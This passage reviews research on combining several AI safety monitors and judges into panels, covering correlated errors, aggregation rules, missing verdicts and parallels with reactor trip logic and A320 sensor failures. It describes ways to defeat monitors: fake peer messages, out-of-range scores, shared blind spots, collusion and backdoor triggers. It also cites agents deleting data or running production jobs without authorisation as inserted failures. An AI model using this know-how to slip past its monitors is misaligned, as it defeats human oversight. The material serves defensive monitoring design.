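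The Ising model, which comes from physics, captures such patterns by giving a weight to each judge's verdict and another to each pair of verdicts. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the weights from between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled cases per task, using six judges:

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted majority | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
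| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel with about 2.2 effective votes. The Ising results suggest that this is too pessimistic for methods that use pairs of verdicts, since the number of effective votes depends only on the average correlation and leaves out the information in particular patterns of agreement. But the two studies used different tasks, and Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their method with majority votes and not with the best single judge, which was Kohli's harder test.

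Their experiments used only yes-or-no verdicts, but they point out that a related model, the Potts model, can handle more than two categories. An operator could use it to treat an abstention as a third verdict and learn, for example, that two particular monitors tend to abstain together on harmful actions. The operator would have to refit the model whenever a monitor changed.

### Keeping weak judges to estimate a probability

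*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping weak judges when an operator has labelled cases and wants a probability instead of a verdict. In theory, an extra judge can never make an ideal forecaster worse, because the forecaster can ignore it. The forecaster can also reverse the verdicts of a judge that is right 30% of the time, which makes that judge as useful as one that is right 70% of the time.

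Before calibration, Li's results agree with Kohli's. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers with objectively correct choices, the three best judges were right 80.3% of the time, while all 38 together were right 73.9% of the time. On RewardBench, which Kohli also used, the five best reached 95.9% and all 104 reached 93.6%.

Li then calibrated the panels by fitting a curve that converts each panel's raw probability into a corrected one, and scored them by log loss, which penalises a forecast more the lower the probability it gave the right answer. The panel of all judges had a loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench and 0.006 on RewardBench, compared with 0.019 and 0.007 for the top five judges. The full panel also did better on two other benchmarks.

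These calibrated results are doubtful. In a related test on JudgeBench, calibration raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%, even though the calibration curve can't distinguish between cases to which the panel gave the same probability. Even a plain majority vote reached 100% after calibration. This is probably because nearly all correct answers in the data had the same label, so the curve could learn to favour that label regardless of the judges' verdicts. If so, the differences between the panels are poor evidence of the value of weak judges.

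The theoretical point still matters for oversight, because a weak monitor's flag can justify blocking an action that every other monitor clears. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, blocking is worthwhile above a 1% probability of harm, so a flag that raises the probability from 0.5% to 2% should change the decision. Kohli measured accuracy, which does not capture the value of such a flag.

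Li's method skips a judge whose verdict is missing, so the absence counts neither for nor against an answer. When four judges that lacked 5–8% of their verdicts were added to a panel of 174, the forecasts got slightly worse under Li's main method and improved under Dawid–Skene. Li recommends reviewing any judge with fewer than 90% readable verdicts, and removing it if the share is around 70% or lower.

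### Judges from the same family

Developers often try to make a panel more independent by using models from different companies. Kohli found that this helped only a little. The mean correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs contained judges from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel made up of the best judge from each family had only 1.93 effective votes.

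In *SynthAVE* the difference was much larger, with a mean correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of its configurations differ only in their prompts, so shared mistakes are unsurprising. Kohli's panel had only two pairs from the same family, too few for a reliable average.

How much independence a second developer adds also seems to depend on the task. In a 2026 conference poster, Balasubramanian and colleagues report how much judges still depend on each other once the Ising model accounts for the correct answer. On toxicity, the dependence was between 0.44 and 0.57 within three model families and 0.30 across families. On relevance, it was between 0.40 and 0.48 within families and 0.38 across them. On summaries, two DeepSeek models depended on each other slightly less than models from different families did. These figures are Ising model weights, not correlations, so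 they can't be compared with Kohli's. Operators have to measure the dependence on the tasks their own monitors perform.

### A message that every reviewer reads

Judges can also err together because they have all read the same misleading message. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which six open models, with between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, reviewed items from six safety datasets. Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a message in which six peers either gave the wrong answer or abstained. The peers were lines of text that Hu and Qu had written, such as "no comment / abstains". The panel blocked an item if at least four of the six models flagged it.

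The table shows the false alarms on harmless items. The last column is the false alarm rate we would expect from the panel if the reviewers had the same individual error rates but voted independently.

| Reviewers judge the item | Average reviewer | Panel | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Again, after six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Again, after six peers call it unsafe | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

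After the wrong message, the panel blocked a harmless item in all 1,483 of its decisions. On average, more than five reviewers flagged each item, and four flags were enough to block it. Measuring the correlation between reviewers' errors would not have revealed this problem, because independent reviewers with the same error rates would have failed just as completely. The message raised each reviewer's false alarm rate, and a majority vote makes a group less accurate than its members when most of them are usually wrong.

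Misses changed much less. When the peers called a harmful item safe instead of staying silent, the average reviewer's miss rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. The effect on the panel varied by dataset. Its miss rate rose from 3.2% to 11.8% on a dataset of moral judgments but fell from 16.4% to 10.2% on a set of chatbot answers.

If a peer's message contradicted the verdict a reviewer gave when its peers were silent, the reviewer switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time. An attacker could therefore use fake peers to stop an agent's work more easily than to get a harmful action approved.

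A different message may cause more misses. Hu and Qu also had a single "senior" authority call harmful items safe. Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict on 99% of the items it had correctly flagged, Llama-3.1-8B on 76%, two others on about a third each, and the remaining two on none. If the reviewers switch independently at these rates, at least three of the six will switch on about 44% of the harmful items that all six had flagged, and the panel will let those items through.

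### Silent peers and being asked again

The panel's false alarm rate rose from 21.6% to 43.0% when the reviewers answered a second time and could see that six peers had abstained. Hu and Qu never asked the reviewers again without mentioning peers, so their experiment can't separate the effect of being asked twice from the effect of seeing the abstentions. Replacing the abstaining peers with peers who gave wrong verdicts added another 57 percentage points.

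The combined effect varied greatly between models. In a related test on two of the datasets, when no peer gave a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B changed 6% of its correct "safe" verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B changed 44%, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B changed most of theirs. Four OpenAI models each changed fewer than 10% with silent peers. So neither a second question nor a list of abstentions makes every model more likely to change a "safe" verdict, but an operator who shows monitors one another's abstentions can't assume that this won't affect their verdicts.

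Newer models did not consistently resist peers that gave wrong verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every eligible "safe" verdict, and GPT-4o mini changed between 78% and 95%, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1 mini changed 8–20%, but the more recent GPT-5.4 mini changed 12–58%. The experiment included none of today's strongest models.

Telling a reviewer to think independently afterwards reversed only 44% of the changed verdicts in Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with enough cases to test. It is safer to collect each monitor's verdict before it sees any discussion and use those verdicts in the vote, which would have kept the panel's false-alarm rate at 21.6%. This keeps messages between monitors from affecting the vote, but a misleading message inside the action they all have to examine can still affect it.

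### Averages and medians of corrupted scores

When monitors return scores instead of verdicts, one monitor can distort the result by choosing an extreme number. If one of N scores is too high by D, the average is too high by D/N. With three monitors and a scale from 0 to 4, for example, a single score of 1,000 moves the average by more than 330 points. Adding monitors increases N, but an adversary can also increase D. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proves on this basis that no panel size limits the possible error in the average.

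The error has no limit only if the software accepts scores outside the scale. If it rejects them, one of three judges can move the average by at most 1.33 points, although that may be enough to move an action's average across a threshold.

Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the judges' scores is smallest. For a single score, this is the ordinary median. If the judges rate several attributes at once, such as helpfulness and correctness, each judge's ratings are a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. An algorithm then finds the geometric median in four steps:

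1. Start from the average of the judges' points.
2. Give each judge a weight of one divided by its distance from the current estimate.
3. Calculate the weighted average and use it as the new estimate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops moving.

Suppose three judges give the ratings (2, 2), (3, 2) and (100, 100). The average is (35, 34.7), but the geometric median is (3, 2), and it stays there if the third judge changes its ratings to (1,000, 1,000). The geometric median withstands one corrupted judge out of three or two out of five, the same limit as a majority vote without abstentions.

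The researchers tested this with 13 open models, from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three sets of chatbot answers. They formed committees of three and corrupted each judge's ratings at random, with a probability of up to 50%. The table compares the typical (root-mean-square) errors of the two methods:

| Corrupted ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| All zeros | The two methods differ by at most about 0.3 points |
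| Mirror image of the correct ratings | The two methods differ by at most about 0.3 points |
| Each attribute randomly at its minimum or maximum | Geometric median better, such as 1.18 against 1.45 with 30% corrupted |
| Numbers far outside the scale | Geometric median better by a factor of ten to a thousand |

In the most extreme case, with 40% of the ratings replaced by numbers far outside the scale of 0 to 4, the average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2. The geometric median's error was over 500 times smaller, but its result was still useless because ratings within the scale could not produce an error that large. The geometric median is unreliable when at least two of the three judges are corrupted, which happens in 35% of cases at this rate. Checking that each rating was within the scale would have helped far more than replacing the average with the geometric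 median.

The advantage against random extremes is more interesting, because a range check would accept all of those ratings. Taking the median of each attribute separately did worse against them, because each rating is plausible by itself and only the combination is suspicious.

The plain average is better than the geometric median when the judges are imprecise but not biased. When the researchers replaced ratings with the correct ones plus random noise, the average was slightly more accurate. It also tended to be more accurate when they corrupted nothing, although the geometric median's error was never more than 6.4% larger. That small increase in error is worth accepting if an operator expects some judges to fail badly.

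Neither formula removes errors that most of the judges share. Acharya and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between whether one judge came close to the correct rating on a case and whether another judge did. Kohli's formula gives a committee of three about 1.5 effective votes at that correlation. Adding a fourth judge made little further difference.

### Unreadable output scored as zero

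The zeros in this experiment imitate the common software practice of recording a zero when a judge's output cannot be read. Acharya and colleagues' program did this for every attribute in 0.6% of cases on HelpSteer 2, a set of answers with human ratings, and in 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, which is multilingual. It could not read the output of the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, in 33% of the HelpSteer 3 cases.

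In these failures, the software counted abstentions as votes. Zero is the lowest rating on HelpSteer 2, so the program recorded a missing rating as a harsh one. On a scale of suspicion, the same error would record a missing score as confidence that the action is safe. Suppose that three monitors score an action from 0 to 1 and the system blocks it if the average is above 0.7. Two monitors return 0.9 and the third returns something unreadable. If the software records the third score as zero, the average is 0.6 and the action runs, whereas leaving that score out gives an average of 0.9 and the system blocks the action.

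The median of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 is still 0.9, so a median of three scores protects against one abstention recorded as a zero, but not two. When the action is harmful, recording an abstention as a zero reduces the panel's lead as much as a manipulated vote does, and twice as much as leaving the abstention out. A panel of three monitors that would otherwise be right can still reach the correct verdict with two scores missing if the software leaves them out, but with only one missing if it records them as zeros.

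Kohli instead replaced each unreadable verdict with a random label. This avoids a consistent bias and made little difference in a study with only 28 such verdicts, but if a monitor failed as often as Gemma-4B, a third of its votes would be random. Skipping the judge, as Li did, preserves the most information, but the operator then needs a default for actions on which too few monitors return a readable score, especially if an agent can produce output that makes monitors fail.

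Acharya and colleagues left the natural failures out of the uncorrupted runs and replaced them with artificial corruption in the others, so they did not measure how much harm the natural failures caused. The 33% figure shows how often a small judge can fail, but not how much a median would help in practice.

### Coordination without an agreement

These results are relevant to collusion because they show how easily honest judges can produce the same votes. The researchers gave the judges no reason to collude and did not observe any doing so by choice.

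On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges all gave the same wrong answer to 29 of the 1,000 pairs. This would almost never happen if their errors were independent, so an investigator who assumed independence would suspect collusion. A fairer test would compare how often the monitors agree on suspicious cases with how often they usually agree on similar ones. The Ising model could provide this baseline, but monitors that colluded on only a few chosen actions would barely change it.

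An attacker can also exploit shared errors instead of manipulating monitors. If five of nine monitors have the same blind spot, an attacker who finds it can get an action past a relative majority. The bound on manipulated monitors doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that the honest monitors that vote are right.

In Hu and Qu's experiment, the coordination came from text that all the reviewers read. An attacker who could write to a shared discussion would have had the same effect as a colluding majority without controlling any reviewer. Keeping the monitors' contexts separate would prevent this and make deliberate collusion harder, but it would not stop monitors with the same backdoor from responding to a trigger in the action itself.

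Acharya and colleagues corrupted each judge's ratings separately, which is easier for the geometric median to withstand than a coordinated attack. If each of three judges is corrupted 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are corrupted in 22% of cases. An adversary who always corrupted two judges at once could do so in 45% of cases with the same number of corrupted ratings. The share of bad scores in a log is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and an operator should also count how often several monitors fail on the same action.

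## The record of deployed systems: reactors, aircraft and AI safeguards

Wrong verdicts harmed nobody in the experiments on model panels, but they can kill people in nuclear reactors and airliners, which also combine several imperfect monitors. The engineers of these systems had to decide in advance how to count a missing reading, and investigators have documented cases in which two sensors agreed and were both wrong.

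### Two-out-of-four logic in reactors

A reactor protection system shuts down, or "trips", the reactor when a measurement such as power or pressure reaches a dangerous level. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training chapter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a design with four channels, each with its own sensors. A channel returns a trip signal, the equivalent of a flag, when its reading reaches a set point. If two of the four channels return trip signals for the same measurement, the system cuts power to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core.

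The chapter justifies using four channels by comparing them with smaller systems. With two channels and a trip on either signal, one faulty channel can shut down the plant needlessly. With three channels and a trip on two signals, one faulty channel can neither cause a needless trip nor prevent a necessary one. But technicians have to test the channels while the reactor is running. In a three-channel system, they set the channel under test to "trip", and one signal from the other two is then enough to stop the reactor. With a fourth channel, they can bypass the one under test and still have a complete two-out-of-three system.

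A bypassed channel never adds a trip signal, so it counts as a clear, and the system still needs two signals from the other three. A channel set to "trip" counts as a flag, so one signal from the other three is enough. The table compares the results if each channel, independently of the others, gives a false signal in 1% of safe situations and misses 1% of dangerous ones. The 1% is illustrative, not an estimate for real plants.

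| Logic | Where it applies | False trips per million safe situations | Failures to trip per million dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | Three channels, one set to "trip" | 19,900 | 100 |
| Two-out-of-three | Three channels, or four with one bypassed | 298 | 298 |
| Two-out-of-four | Four channels in service | 592 | 4 |
| One-out-of-three | Four channels, one set to "trip" | 29,701 | 1 |

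With all four channels in service, a false trip takes at least two false signals, and a failure to trip takes at least three channels that miss the danger. The probabilities are

1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 · 0.01 · 0.99³ ≈ 0.000592 and 4 · 0.01³ · 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004.

Bypassing one channel halves the false trips but makes failures to trip 75 times as common. Setting it to "trip" cuts failures to trip to a quarter but makes false trips 50 times as common. Both increases get larger as the channels become more reliable. For a small error rate p, a bypass multiplies failures to trip by about 3/(4p), or 750 when p is 0.1%.

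Regulators therefore limit how long a bypass may last. Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a fact sheet from a supplier of test equipment, reports that some plants still set a channel to "trip" for testing, but many now bypass it. The NRC allows this for a limited time because the added risk is very small. A letter from the B&WOG, a group of reactor owners, mentions that a broken channel may be bypassed for 48 hours, after which the operator must set it to "trip". The owners wanted permission to leave the channel bypassed indefinitely, as several plants already could.

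With the error rates in the table, one 48-hour bypass a year raises the average probability of a failure to trip from 4.0 to 5.6 in a million. A bypass that lasts all year raises it to 298 in a million. Under the 48-hour rule, a missing channel counts as a clear while the outage is short and as a flag once it is long. An operator of AI monitors could do the same, for example by counting a crashed monitor as a clear for the first hour and as a flag after that.

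### Power failures and readings out of range

The reactor needs a continuous current to keep running, so a complete loss of power to the protection system trips it. Losing one of the system's four power supplies should neither cause a trip nor prevent one. But the affected part of the logic counts the dead channel as a trip signal, so one more signal from any of the other three channels is enough to cause a trip there. The system thus treats an unplanned silence as a flag, but it treats a technician's deliberate bypass as a clear. Each bypass needs a key, and the plant makes only one key available for each kind of trip, so nobody can bypass two channels for the same kind of trip at once.

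Some reactor measurements are useful only in certain conditions, much as a monitor is useful only within its remit. The "loss of load" trip, for example, isn't needed below 15% of full power, so each of the four channels automatically bypasses it there, using its own reading of the power level. The trip is disabled only when at least three channels read 15% or less, so one faulty power reading cannot disable it. If a single router decides which specialist monitors to call, one mistake by the router can exclude a monitor that was needed.

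The channels also vote separately on each measurement. In the NRC's example, steam leaks slowly from a steam generator into the containment building. One channel detects high pressure in the building, and another detects low pressure in the steam generator. Both have detected a real problem, but the reactor keeps running until another channel also detects low pressure in the steam generator. Similarly, if AI monitors vote separately on each type of harm and two votes are needed to act, two monitors can flag the same output for different harms without triggering a response.

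The calculations assume that the channels fail independently. Suppose a shared fault disables all four channels in one emergency in 100,000. This adds 10 failures per million emergencies to the 4 in the table. A fifth channel would prevent nearly all of the 4 but would not prevent any of the 10. Engineers try to prevent shared faults by giving each channel its own sensors and power supply, and by keeping these sensors separate from those used to control the plant.

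### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets an aircraft's wings. If it becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The Airbus A320 measures it with three small vanes on the fuselage, and its flight computers intervene when the wings are close to stalling.

On 27 November 2008, an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking the aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand, according to the French accident investigation bureau (BEA, *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*). *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) explains that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during the flight.

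Albright reproduces the BEA's findings on an aviation website. Sensors 1 and 2 stopped at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, within about two minutes of each other. Both values were normal for cruising, so the system gave no warning of a blockage. But the aircraft also estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel it had burned. When the estimates disagreed, the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but nobody noticed it. This comparison could detect the fault because ice in the sensors affected only one of the two estimates.

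During the approach, the crew decided to test the stall protections at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specified 14,000. The captain let the aircraft slow down and waited for the computers to intervene, but they did not, because sensors 1 and 2 still indicated about 4 degrees. A stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes the warning to the third sensor. The crew lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the warning.

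The working sensor could therefore trigger an alarm by itself, but not the protections. Requiring less evidence for an alarm than for automatic action is often sensible, because a false alarm usually does less harm than an unnecessary manoeuvre. On this flight, however, the alarm came when the aircraft was already close to a stall and had little height to recover.

The BEA concluded that the crew lost control after an improvised demonstration of protections that the blocked sensors had disabled. Its statement of causes, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, also cites factors including the low height, the rinsing of the aircraft without protecting the sensors, and the lack of rules for such flights. The BEA's four recommendations covered non-commercial flights, equipment testing, changes between flight control modes and recovery from an approaching stall. None covered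 improving how the computers compared the sensors.

### The same fault on Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, two of the angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at about 4.5 degrees as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The angle at which stall protection activates falls as the aircraft flies faster, and when it had dropped to 4.2 degrees, the frozen readings exceeded it. As soon as the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. This account comes from an interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau that draws on Airbus's analysis (BFU, 2015).

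The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the control stick fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet below the highest point of the climb. The captain then had to hold the stick more than halfway back for almost an hour to stay level.

The same kind of fault thus caused a miss on flight 888T, where the real angle rose while the readings stayed low. It caused a false alarm on flight 1829, where the limit fell below readings that had not changed.

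According to the BFU's report, the computers compare each of the three readings with the average of all three and reject any that is too far away. Unless they have rejected sensor 1 or 2, they use only those two in further calculations. The third sensor is only a check on the others, and it cannot outvote two sensors that agree. If the frozen sensors both read x and the working one reads y, the average is (2x + y)/3, so the working sensor is ⅔|y − x| away from it and each frozen one is only ⅓|y − x| away.

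For example, if the two frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the real angle is 1.5, the average is 3.5, which is 1 degree from the frozen readings and 2 degrees from the correct one. The computers will therefore reject the correct reading first, whatever the threshold. On flight 1829 they rejected it about a minute after the protection activated, so the rejection did not cause the descent. Two faulty sensors out of three also exceed the bound on manipulated monitors, which requires five sensors to tolerate two faulty ones.

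The rejection misled the people trying to find the fault, because a maintenance message named sensor 3. The crew wrote to the airline's technicians, who suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off unit 3, which processed the working sensor's signal. Switching it off changed nothing, so the crew switched it back on. The technicians then looked at the readings and realised that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they had only one source left, and they turned off the stall protection and changed to a mode with fewer automatic functions. The pilots no longer had to pull on the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

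The crew had solved the problem by replacing a false reading with a missing one. The computers could not detect that two matching readings were wrong, but they responded safely when too few readings were available. An operator who suspects that an AI monitor has been manipulated can likewise improve the decision by disconnecting it, provided the rule for combining verdicts has a safe default when too few monitors remain.

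### What regulators and Airbus changed

The crew had found no suitable procedure in the aircraft's handbook. About a month later, Airbus issued one, telling pilots to switch off two of the three units and warning that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the descent. The next day, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory and required airlines to inform crews before their next flight.

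Regulators later tried to stop the sensors from freezing at the same time. EASA's directive *Navigation* (2015) covered the replacement of angle-of-attack sensors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to replace certain sensors, and to inspect others and test their heating.

Regulators also required better fault detection. In 2016, the FAA ordered new flight computer software for the A320 family to detect blocked sensors, even when several were blocked at once. After reports of multiple blockages, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a further upgrade. This upgrade applied to 1,250 aircraft registered in the United States and cost up to $8,225 per aircraft.

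All these measures are meant to prevent or detect faulty readings before the computers use them. Agreement between sensors is weak evidence that they are working if one cause can block several of them, but a reading that stays constant while the aircraft manoeuvres is suspicious whatever the other sensors show. The BFU collected data from airlines on how often this had happened to individual sensors. An operator of AI monitors could track how much each monitor's scores vary and regularly test it on actions whose correct verdict is known.

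### How AI products combine monitors

Claude Code and Codex use simpler arrangements than a vote. Claude Code blocks an action only if both its quick filter and its slower classifier flag it, so the classifier can clear an action that the filter flagged. Anthropic's error rates imply that the classifier clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but also about 11% of the harmful actions the filter catches.

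A design of this kind needs a default for when the slower classifier fails. If the software blocks an action only after the classifier confirms the filter's flag, nothing is blocked while the classifier is down. If the software instead blocks on the filter's flag alone, false alarms rise and misses fall to the filter's own rates until the classifier is working again. For irreversible actions, the software should usually block on the filter's flag alone.

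OpenAI's Codex lets a reviewing agent veto another agent's request. It reports a timeout separately from a veto, so the agent and its operator can tell a missing verdict from an objection. With only one reviewer, however, there is no other verdict to use when that reviewer fails, so the default decides the case.

### Apollo Research's comparison of judges and ensembles

Other monitors review an agent's work after the agent has finished. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 language models in this role, alone and in combination. The researchers took real coding sessions and had a model insert failures such as exposed passwords or personal data, unauthorised deletions and ignored instructions. Each of the 16 models then read the 2,904 resulting sessions and scored the severity of the failure from 1 to 10.

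An ensemble's score is the plain average of its members' scores. Apollo Research compared the scores with reference values from a more elaborate process, in which several models reviewed each session and were told which failure it contained. The table shows the cost of scoring one session and the rank correlation with the reference values, which is 1 if a judge ranks the sessions in the same order.

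| Judges | Cost per session | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, without extended reasoning | $0.19 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.42 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.89 | 0.92 |

Scoring 10,000 sessions would cost $1,900 with Sonnet 5 and $8,900 with the three-model ensemble. The average error against the reference scores fell from about 0.9 points for the best single judge to about 0.85 for the best pair and 0.82 for the best three.

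For a cheaper combination, Apollo Research recommends Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 Nano, at $0.044 per session, although it considers GPT-5.4 Nano rarely useful alone. It found that averaging two cheap models often beat running an expensive one once, and that adding a different model almost always worked better than running the same one twice. Repeated runs of one model average out its random errors but not its bias, while different models' biases can partly offset each other.

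The best ensembles all combined models from different developers. The errors of some Claude models had a correlation of up to 0.78, and two judges with errors that correlated provide only about 1.1 effective votes. The errors of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were almost as correlated, at 0.76, but the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.

The real advantage of ensembles is probably smaller than these figures. Apollo Research picked the best combinations and measured them on the same data, and describes the results as an upper limit on the gain. The reference scores also came from several models, so an average of several models may match them partly because both were produced in a similar way. The researchers did check 100 of the reference scores by hand and agreed with 99.

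### Thresholds and missing scores in an average

Two of Apollo Research's examples show how averaging changes individual decisions. In one, an agent that should only have fixed a bug and written tests also ran a full production process, which changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

| Session | Reference | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of the three |
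|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised production run | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Public website token | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3.7 |

If the operator flags every score of 7 or more, GPT-5.5 alone catches the production run but raises a false alarm on the token. The average avoids the false alarm but misses the production run. With a threshold of 5, the average classifies both correctly. Averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle, so an operator who replaces a single judge with an ensemble should choose a new threshold.

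Apollo Research gives no rule for a judge that fails to return a score. Omitting the missing score is better than recording it as zero, but it can still skew the average when some judges are systematically harsher than others. Suppose the threshold is 6. The production run just reaches it with all three scores, but if GPT-5.5 returns nothing, the average of the other two is 5.5 and the session passes. If Opus 4.8 fails instead, the average rises to 6.5. The operator could reduce this effect by measuring each judge's usual bias on labelled sessions and correcting for it before averaging.

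A missing score also matters less here than in a system that blocks actions, because the judges review completed sessions and an operator can usually rerun a failed judge before anyone relies on the result. Apollo Research recommends no review threshold and leaves that choice to the user of the monitoring system.

A single judge's rank correlation also varied by up to about 0.15 between types of failure, which the overall correlations don't show. Deletions were among the easiest failures to score, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most models. An operator who is mainly worried about deletions should therefore choose judges by their results on deletions.

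### Faults, silence and overrides

The three fields differ in what they recognise as a fault, in their response to silence and in who can overrule the monitors:

| | Reactor channels | A320 family sensors | AI monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a fault | A loss of power, or a reading that differs from the other channels' in a routine check | A reading too far from the average of the three | In Codex, a timeout, which it reports separately from a denial |
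| What silence triggers | A step towards shutdown, unless a technician has bypassed the channel | With one source left, fewer automatic protections and more control for the pilots | Depends on the product; Apollo Research gives no rule |
| Who can override | A technician with a key, for one channel at a time | The pilots, by switching off units | In Apollo Research's design, the user sets the threshold for review |

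The systems respond differently to silence because they have different safe states. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its computers hand control to the pilots. A coding agent can usually wait, so the reactor's default suits irreversible actions such as deleting a database. An agent that controls a moving vehicle may need a default closer to the aircraft's, with a person ready to take over.

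A person who takes over also needs to know which monitor to disconnect. The pilots of flight 1829 could intervene this way from the start, but they needed about 55 minutes, and help from the ground, to find the right switch. An AI operator can prepare by writing and testing a procedure for disconnecting each monitor. The procedure should include examining the monitors that agree as well as the one that disagrees.

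Overrides can also outlast their purpose. In the NRC's reactor design, operators can bypass the trip for low steam generator pressure while they cool down the plant, but only with a key and only when the pressure is already below a set limit. If the pressure rises above that limit, the bypass ends automatically. An AI system's operator who lets someone overrule a monitor could limit the permission similarly, for example to one task and one folder, so that it ends when the agent goes beyond either.
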